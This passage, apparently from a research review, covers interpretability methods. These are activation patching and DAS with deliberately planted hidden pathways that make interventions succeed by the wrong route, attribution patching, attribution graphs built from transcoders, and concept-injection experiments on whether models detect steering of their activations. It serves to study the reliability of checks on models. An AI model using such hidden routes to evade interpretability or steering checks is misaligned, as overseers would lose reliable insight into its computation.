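where x is the input to that layer's MLP at the last token, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. It becomes active only if an intervention pushes x further along u than any prompt does. Half of the units respond to directions in which natural activations vary a lot, and half to directions in which they hardly vary.

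There are four kinds of pathway, which differ in how they affect the answer:

- Silent pathways write to the residual stream through new units.
- Hijacking pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways drive 128 existing neurons but never push any of them outside its usual range, so only the combination is unusual.

The team ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full patches, added mean differences of various strengths and several versions of DAS. They could repeat any intervention with the pathways switched off. An intervention was a wrong-route success if it produced the expected answer with the pathways on but not with them off.

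### Distance from natural activations

An obvious way to look for wrong-route successes is to measure how far the patched activation is from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how activations usually vary together. It flags a patch as pernicious if the distance is above 2 and the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference.

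Liu and Chen tested several such distances on successful interventions only. They scored each distance by how often it was larger for a wrong-route success than for a genuine one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so the wrong-route successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. On the agreement task, it never scored above 0.62. The Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway.

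Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change tip the decision, whereas a genuine success often requires a larger change. Injecting less tracer reduces the error from a mass effect in PET, but here the intervention that looks like the smaller dose may take the wrong route.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a better control. It reports that interventions at one token changed a model's stated confidence, while interventions at the next token had a very different effect on confidence despite moving activations about as far from their original values. This is good evidence that general disruption didn't cause the change in confidence, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that only interventions at the first token can reach.

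### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch. For each neuron in the later MLPs, they record the range it covers at the last token in ordinary runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end. Then they repeat the patched run and clamp every neuron to its range, so that a value above the range becomes the top of the range. If the answer relied on unusual activity, the logit difference falls. They call the result the hidden-pathway contribution:

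contribution = fall in logit difference ÷ typical logit difference in ordinary runs

If the logit difference rises instead, the contribution counts as zero. The test can be run without knowing where the pathways are. A harmless divergence scores zero because it never reaches the later neurons.

These are the scores on the pronoun task. "Visible" covers the silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, all of which push individual units outside their normal range.

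| Model | Nearest natural activation, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Across both tasks, clamping scored 0.82 to 1.00 on visible pathways, partly by design. A silent unit's normal range is zero, so clamping it does almost the same thing as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They treat these results as a check that the method works at all.

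In-range pathways are the harder test. Clamping detects them poorly because, as in the circle example, each neuron's value is normal and only the combination is unusual. Liu and Chen therefore tried moving each layer's activations towards similar natural ones before clamping (the projection in the last column). This helped in both Pythia models. For Qwen on the pronoun task, nothing they tried was reliably better than chance.

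The scores for successful interventions can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, wrong-route successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and one measure's score dropped by 0.21. They therefore rely on averages over many configurations.

### DAS uses the pathways it can find

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained the pathways. On the pronoun task, visible pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes, depending on the model and kind of pathway. A high interchange intervention accuracy in these models would have been almost entirely misleading.

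The share was lower for agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger. It was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 but reached 76 percent in Qwen. Fewer successes went through in-range pathways, between 6 and 25 percent on the pronoun task.

Training DAS on the unmodified model did not always prevent the problem. When the researchers applied the resulting directions to models with visible pathways, at up to four times the normal swap strength, the pathways dominated 31 to 77 percent of the successes on the pronoun task. The stronger swaps may well be part of the cause, but the published percentages don't separate them from weaker ones.

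To try to exclude the genuine signal, they then barred DAS from the 32 directions in which activations varied most and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task, DAS still succeeded in 8 to 26 percent of cases with visible pathways present, and 76 to 100 percent of those successes came mainly through the pathways.

The experiment shows that DAS will use a hidden pathway when it is easier than the model's own. These percentages don't measure how common such pathways are. Liu and Chen made theirs strong enough that pushing a unit's input one standard deviation past its threshold changes the logit difference by about 3.

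### Training DAS to stay closer

Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the DAS training objective, which they call the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a patch should produce an activation that stands for a plural subject in the present tense. The researcher averages natural activations that have both properties to get a target h*, and penalises the patched activation ĥ for differing from it:

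loss = ½ × (length of ĥ − h*)² − ½ × cos(ĥ, h*)

Adding a small amount of this loss to DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model moved the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a small artificial task, training only on a modified version of the loss cut the distance between the natural and patched distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting directions also worked better on classes not used in training.

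*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) takes a related approach, fitting a curved surface to a model's natural activations and steering along that surface instead of in a straight line.

Both methods control the activation at the point of the intervention, but Liu and Chen found that closeness there is a poor sign of genuine success. Grant and colleagues also say that reducing the divergence doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active. Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in the later layers. In GPT-2, on the pronoun task, this reduced the share of DAS successes that came mainly through visible pathways from at least 98.5 percent to less than 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. But when they also barred DAS from the genuine signal, it still succeeded in 17 to 41 percent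 of cases, and at least 92 percent of those successes relied mainly on the pathways. The penalty helps DAS use the natural route if one is available, but DAS can still succeed without one, so a success isn't evidence that one exists.

### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

Finally, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways, and added the name-completion task for three of them. They counted a success as suspect if clamping removed more than a typical logit difference. For full patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 percent of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were suspect in Qwen.

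Preventing DAS from using the main directions did not change this in Pythia-6.9B. DAS succeeded in 24 to 33 percent of cases on average when only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction were excluded, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspect. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued.

In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on agreement (32 percent) and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task (14 percent) were suspect with the same directions excluded. Excluding the four most variable directions instead of one gave similar figures, including 30 percent on agreement. All the suspect successes came from patches at the last token in layer 20 and involved normally active neurons that the patch had driven outside their usual range.

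Liu and Chen call them candidates because they can't switch off a pathway in an unmodified model to check. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, as they do when researchers remove an attention head, which could exaggerate the fall in the logit difference. The evidence for hidden pathways in real models comes from an unusual experiment that bars DAS from the directions it would normally select, and the standard methods show almost no such evidence.

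The low figures are reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold identified 80 to 94 percent of wrong-route successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those through in-range ones. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route through attention heads or other positions. The 0.8 percent figure is therefore good evidence that standard patches on these tasks rarely depend on individual MLP neurons with abnormal values, but it provides almost no evidence about unusual combinations of normal values, which a patch is most likely to create.

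## Gradients and attribution graphs: making the disturbance small

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what a patch would do, and attribution graphs use them to divide each step of a computation among its inputs. Computing gradients doesn't change the run, so it can't activate a hidden pathway. The units Liu and Chen planted are below their thresholds in an ordinary run, so their gradients are zero and they add nothing to the result.

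### Estimating a patch without performing it

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposes a fast way to search a network for activations that matter. The method estimates a patch's effect on the logit difference by multiplying the change the patch would make to an activation by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. If a patch would change two numbers in a head's output by +0.5 and −0.2, and their gradients are 2 and 1, the estimate is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

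All the estimates come from one run on each prompt and one gradient calculation, which together take about as much computing as four runs. Real patching needs a separate run for each activation. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each of them at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, or about 30,000 times as much computing as the estimates.

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The estimates matched the patches well for the outputs of heads and of most layers, but badly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. Normalisation is part of the reason, because whether a change counts as small depends on the size of the rest of the residual stream, and a patch to the whole stream replaces all of it. Nanda therefore recommends using the method to find candidates, which researchers can then patch properly.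 A false positive adds one extra run, but researchers may never properly test a component that the estimate misses.

### Where the estimate fails

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two situations in which the estimate misses important components. One is saturated attention. A head's attention weights add up to 1, and once a single position has nearly all the weight, a small change to its score barely changes the weights. If only that score changes, the position's weight is the sigmoid σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score's lead over the others. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. A patch that lowers s by 8 cuts the weight to 0.12, a fall of 0.88, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.02.

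The remedy is to recalculate the attention weights with the patched value and use the gradient only for the rest of the computation. Doing this for all the heads together takes less computing than two extra runs.

The gradient estimate can also fail when a head's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by just 10 percent, the estimate is 0.01 and the head looks unimportant. Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the negative effect stops it from canceling the positive one. They call the method with both remedies AtP\*. In their tests on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention came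 from the first remedy.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates from ordinary attribution patching with the effects of real patches in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error, as a share of the range of true effects, varied from 7 percent for comparing numbers in Gemma-2-2B to 69 percent for facts in Pythia-410M. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, one head that detects repeated names had 4.4 times the effect that attribution patching estimated. The head ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by attribution patching.

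### Correcting the estimate

The gradient gives the slope at the starting point, and the estimate assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to the patched value. If δ is the change in the activation, the true effect is

ΔL = δ·∇L + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. This is the same kind of curvature that limits the interaction effect.

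Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. The curvature from these layers was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own and almost uncorrelated with it. They therefore calculate the second term for the whole network, which takes one more gradient calculation. For large changes, they divide the path to the patched value into five steps and repeat the calculation at each. The table gives the error in percent.

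| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name completion | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot on name completion and doubled the error. On facts, the five-step correction removed 21 to 23 percent of the error in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 6 to 8 percent in the other three models. So much remaining error is odd, because with enough steps the slopes along the path must add up to exactly the effect of the patch. An older ten-step method left almost the same errors on facts in the smaller models, so finer steps probably wouldn't help. Either the response changes very abruptly somewhere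 along the path, or the estimate and the patch don't measure quite the same thing.

Real patches can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that most of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patch a small representative sample of neurons, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the neurons they didn't patch. They also patch the neurons with the largest estimated effects, for a total of 256 patches per layer. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

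Like the lumped constant for deoxyglucose, this correction depends on measurements made under the right conditions. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead of from a representative sample, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in attention heads' average effects by 75 to 79 percent on facts, but raised it by 52 percent on name completion in one of the two models.

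All these corrections bring the estimate closer to the effect of a real patch, so it also inherits the patch's faults. If the patch would activate a hidden pathway, an accurate estimate has to include that pathway's contribution.

### Holding the gate fixed

Even a perfect gradient measures how the output responds to a change in an input, which can differ from how much of the existing output that input supplies. The two can differ in a single unit, such as one that outputs z·σ(z), where z is the sum of two inputs. Many current models use this function. The sigmoid σ(z) acts as a gate that lets through a fraction of z. If both inputs are 1, then z is 2, the gate is at 0.881 and the output is 1.762.

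| Calculation | Each input | Total for both | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gate, with the gate held fixed | 0.881 | 1.762 | How much of the present output passes through from this input? |
| Input × gradient | 1.091 | 2.182 | How fast would the output change with this input, scaled up to the whole input? |
| Output lost by removing the input | 1.031 | 2.061 | How much lower would the output be without this input? |

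The gradient is higher than 0.881 because a larger input also opens the gate further, which adds 0.210. Removing one input lowers the gate from 0.881 to 0.731, so the output loses 0.881 from that input and 0.150 from the other, or 1.031 in total. The losses from removing each input separately add up to 2.062, while removing both together lowers the output by 1.762.

Only the fixed-gate contributions add up to the output, as the fractions of de Hevesy's lead added up to the whole. The same arithmetic applies to labelled molecules in a saturated system.

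But no label keeps the two inputs' shares apart here, so researchers have to choose a rule for dividing the output between them. The rule can produce negative shares, whereas no fraction of de Hevesy's solution could contain a negative amount of lead. With inputs of 3 and −1, for example, z is still 2, but the shares are 2.642 and −0.881. If one signal sets a gate and another passes through it, the rule assigns the first a contribution of zero, even if the output would disappear without the first signal.

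### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this kind of accounting to whole language models. Their attribution graphs show how much each part of a model's computation on one prompt contributes to later parts. They did not use the model's own neurons as the parts, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

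1. They train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has millions of features, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the real MLP outputs with few features active at a time. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token.
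2. For a chosen prompt, they put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. They hold the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation at their values from the original run. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, they add the difference back as a fixed error term.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, and to the logits.
4. They remove the parts with little influence on the answer, which typically leaves a tenth as many features and other nodes, and group features with similar roles by hand.

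The method builds on *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which trained transcoders to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the activations at one place.

With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants. The contributions are therefore

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t
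input to t = sum of the contributions from all earlier features, tokens and error terms

A feature outputs its input unchanged if the input is above a threshold and outputs zero otherwise, so its gate is either fully open or fully closed. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that a single gradient calculation from t gives all the contributions to t, provided the software blocks the gradient at the nonlinear parts.

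Fixing the divisors also keeps normalisation from hiding a contribution. In the earlier example, the activation of length 4 had a response of zero, but with the divisor fixed at 4, its contribution is the full output of 1.

One graph describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "36+59=". Some features compute the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Others estimate the sum at about 92. Later features combine the two results to give 95.

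The error terms make the contributions in a graph add up to the correct total for any transcoder, however bad, so a correct total is no evidence that the features are the right ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also points out that the error terms are specific to one input, so the match with the original model holds only for that input.

Error terms receive no contributions from anything earlier, so influence that comes from one can't be traced back any further. In one example graph, 61 percent of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt, and the rest started in error terms. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku responded to a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost everything on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not find out what had activated the refusal features.

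### Why the model attended there

When attention is held fixed, a graph includes what a head carries from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the first position. Fixed gates have the same problem, since whatever opened the gate gets no credit. For some prompts, the omitted step is the most important one.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this prediction. It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ordinary activation patching, which lets attention change, can find the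 heads responsible in the first example.

An attribution graph also shows only active features. A feature that matters because something suppressed it, such as one that would have made the model decline to answer, doesn't appear unless researchers already suspect it matters and add it.

### Large doses to check a small one

Checking a graph disturbs the original model, although drawing one doesn't. Ameisen and colleagues change a group of features in the original model and look at whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. In the addition example, they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98. The tens digit didn't change, which supports the idea of separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. The new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give, but suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict.

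*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation of this kind primarily explains the substitute. It accepts that interventions are a partly independent check, because the original model produces the new answer. If the substitute misrepresents the computation, some of the effects it predicts should fail to appear.

The doses in these checks are large. To suppress a feature, the researchers usually set it to the negative of its original value, because setting it to zero often changes the answer too little. In another example, one feature had only a minor effect at −1 times its original value, so they used −5 times. When they activate an inactive feature, they often make it much stronger than it ever is in ordinary text. They suspect they need such large doses because an intervention captures only part of the mechanism.

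A feature's activation is never negative in an ordinary run, so these interventions put the model in a state that no input produces. The last section's doubts about hidden pathways therefore apply to the checks, but not to the graph.

The checks are also less demanding than they look. The researchers keep attention fixed during the intervention, as they do in the graph, so the same fixed weights determine both the prediction and the result. A direct contribution from one feature to the next is therefore almost certain to pass the test. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say the real test is whether the effects further downstream are right. They also usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect.

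### How faithful is the replacement?

Like FDG, a transcoder stands in for something else, so researchers need to know where it departs from the original.

The simplest test is to run the replacement without error terms or fixed attention. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard ones, which the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on a different set of prompts, so the two figures aren't comparable.

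A transcoder can match a network's outputs without using the same mechanism. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows this with a small network that computes the absolute value of x with two units, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The transcoder could, for example, have a feature that responds only to one very common input and supplies the answer for that input directly.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared how the two models respond to changes. Across 20 prompts, they removed each feature from the original model and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, which is good evidence that the graphs identify many of the right connections.

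A more general test disturbed the original model and the local replacement in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew from layer to layer. The sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed divisors cause this, since normalisation adjusts to a disturbance in the original model but not in the replacement. If so, fixing the divisors, which makes contributions add up, also makes the graph worse at predicting the effects of large interventions.

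Because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to every later layer, it can skip steps that the original model performs. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder restricted to single layers gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read, but it may hide real computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a small network of logical operations whose workings were known. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same behaviour. The paper also found that the usual training penalty on active features can encourage such shortcuts.

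In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski tested transcoders that each replace a single MLP. They compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input, with the MLP's. In Gemma 3 4B the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same pattern of responses. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copied one of the MLP's own neurons. The other features alone reached only about 0.05.

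They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only 22,000 of the first one's features reappeared in the second, and about half of those were copies of neurons. If a feature depends on the starting values, it is hard to argue that it is part of the original model.

Neurons may therefore be better parts than is commonly thought. Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only a model's strongly active neurons reproduced its behaviour less well than a transcoder did. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this, but after they trained one additional matrix to adjust the neurons' combined output, the result matched the original model's predictions more closely than the transcoders did.

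Their Jacobian test covers only small changes, and they did not test how the transcoders respond to interventions. Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary and comes from two models. Features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less, which may mean that these connections are unfaithful too.

Transcoders did better at isolating specific concepts. For about three quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found a transcoder feature that responded most strongly to that phrase, but they found almost no such neurons. This could mean that transcoders separate concepts that the model mixes together in its neurons. Transcoders are also trained tools, though, so like probes they may find information that the model never uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these features.

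## Concept injection: models that report the inserted signal

To check an attribution graph, researchers change some of a model's features and see how its answer changes. In a concept injection experiment, they make a similar change by adding a vector that represents a known concept, such as bread, then ask the model whether it has noticed anything. Some models reply that they detect an unexpected thought about bread. A model that reports the injection has reacted to it, whereas a tracer dose is supposed to be too small to cause a reaction.

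### Making and injecting the vector

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made concept vectors for several of Anthropic's Claude models. The model receives the prompt "Tell me about bread", and Lindsey records the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply. The same recording for many other words gives an average to subtract:

bread vector = activation for "bread" − average activation for other words

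The subtraction removes what all these prompts have in common, such as a request for information. The remainder represents bread and anything else that sets this prompt apart from the others.

In the test prompt, Lindsey tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so on some trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, Lindsey multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it at the layer it came from, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the reply. The prompt is the same on every trial, so it contains no clue to the concept.

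A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last rule, a model could infer the concept from what it had already written. In one trial, a model denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" and changed its answer.

### What Claude reported

Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect a thought.

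An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. A bread vector might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, which it could do by claiming to detect a thought about it. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to invite the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still reported the injection in 18 percent of 50 trials.

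Opus 4.1 also reported some random vectors, but only 9 of 100, and only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in the main experiment. The words it gave for them followed no pattern, so a model may be able to report a change without being able to identify it.

The reports depend heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept.

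### Too weak and too strong

At low injection strengths, models usually report nothing, though some injections still affect the answer. After an injection of "ocean", one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominates the response. A model injected with "dust" claimed to see a speck of dust, and still stronger injections often produced garbled text. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best for Opus 4.1, though it failed to detect some concepts at strengths where it detected others.

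These strengths multiply vectors of different lengths, so they are hard to compare across layers or models. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) instead set the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. They showed a plain grey picture to six models that can process images, and asked each model what it saw and whether it detected an injected thought.

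Gemma 3 27B usually did not report an injected vector when its length was 10 percent of the activation's. At 20 percent, the model reported an injection on 44.7 percent of trials, and on 34.7 percent of trials it also named the concept correctly without claiming to see it in the blank picture. At 40 percent, it claimed to see the concept in the picture about half the time, and its replies sometimes did not follow the required format.

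Random vectors at the 20 percent dose produced no reports in 150 trials. A vector's length is a poor measure of its dose here, as it was when researchers removed directions that probes had found. Models also differ greatly. Qwen3.5-35B named only 10 percent of concepts even at its best setting, a vector 1.3 times as long as its activation. Of the six models, only Gemma clearly named concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind.

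### From disturbance to report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to look for the features behind these reports in Gemma 3 27B. They found two groups, gate features and evidence carriers. Gate features promote the answer "No". They are most active when nothing is injected, and their activity falls as the injected vector gets longer, whether it points along a concept's direction or the opposite way. Evidence carriers are in earlier layers, mostly just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injected vector gets longer in particular directions, and together they suppress the gate features.

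The model therefore says "No" by default, and reports a thought when the evidence carriers have suppressed the gates enough.

To test this, the researchers injected concepts but reset the gate features to their values from an undisturbed run. Reports of an injected thought fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they inserted the gate features' values from an injected run into an undisturbed one, the model falsely reported injected thoughts in up to 25.1 percent of trials.

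Naming the concept depends less on the gates. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, and let the model fill in the concept. The model named the concept correctly 57.7 percent of the time before they reset the gates and 46.2 percent afterwards.

The evidence for the carriers is weaker. Removing all of them roughly doubled the main gate's activity, but there are hundreds of thousands of them, and removing only the top-ranked ones hardly changed the model's reports. The carriers and gates are also both transcoder features, which may not match the parts the model itself uses.

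In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by patching attention heads directly. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens and asked the model which token, if any, they had altered. In three models from different families, a set of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which token it chose. When the researchers redirected the later heads' attention to a different token, the models most often named that token instead.

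Macar and colleagues had found that removing attention layers barely affected detection. The tasks may explain the difference. Zou and colleagues disturbed a single earlier token, and only attention can carry information from there to the position where the model answers. Macar and colleagues' injection also reached that position, so detection didn't need attention in the same way.

### When the ability appears

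Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported detecting a thought in about 40 percent of trials, with or without an injection. Macar and colleagues looked for the training stage that changes this in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish versions from every stage. Training on example answers did not help. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, reduced false reports almost to zero, while the model still reported some real injections.

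The researchers then repeated this stage themselves. With normal preference pairs, the model reported a thought 14.4 percentage points more often on injection trials than on control trials. With shuffled pairs, the difference was 0.6 points, and training on only the preferred answers made the model worse than chance. They don't know why learning to prefer one answer to another has this effect, since none of the types of training data they tried was essential.

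Base models can nevertheless locate a disturbance more often than chance. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one had been disturbed. The base model was right 89.6 percent of the time when they added the vector at the first layer and 37.7 percent when they added it at layer 6, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. So base models can use the disturbance in an answer, even though they can't reliably report whether there was one.

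### Training models to detect steering

Developers can also train models directly to detect injections. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 500 concepts. Half of the steering examples contained an injected concept vector, and the model had to name the concept. In the rest, the prompt suggested the wrong concept, the added vector was random, or there was no injection.

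On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of injections and named the concept in 71.2 percent. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3 percent. None of the seven models reported an injection when there was none. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was close to zero below an injection strength of 1 and above 90 percent at a strength of 2.

Detecting the vector did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked factual questions while adding vectors that pushed towards a wrong answer. After the detection training, all five models gave that wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, which doesn't count as giving the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent.

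The training also raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1 percent to 23 percent, without any steering. The experiment therefore shows only that detecting steering didn't protect these models, not that detection makes a model easier to steer. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) cites work by McKenzie and colleagues in which models noticed steering and recovered from it, so the two abilities can occur together.

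### Unusual prompts

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has injected a vector. A model that detects only that its state is unusual would therefore get the same score as one that detects the injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two abilities by adding prompts that make a model's state unusual through text alone. These prompts tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

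Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed the original two-way test, reporting many injections with very few false positives. But they also often classified the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely passed the two-way test but failed the three-way one.

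Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anomalies in general, and that the original test cannot show that the models monitor their own activations. They do not conclude that models lack this ability. They also could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations.

Some small models may not even detect an anomaly. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that an injection made Llama 3.1 8B lean towards "yes" on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" as well as on the question about injected thoughts. This bias explained all of the model's apparent detection. Lindsey's tests with unrelated questions make it an unlikely explanation for Opus 4.1, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ruled it out similarly for Gemma.

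Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly inside the network can be a form of introspection if the report depends on the internal change and does more than translate it directly into words. Their models also responded to more than the size of the disturbance, since they could not locate random vectors of the same length. However, the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best in earlier trials, so the overall accuracy of 44 to 66 percent is higher than it would be for concepts in general.

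In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran a year's worth of these experiments on many models and calls the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other explanations can account for much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that companies with access to stronger models need to show that those models are different.

### Why an anomaly detector is still a problem

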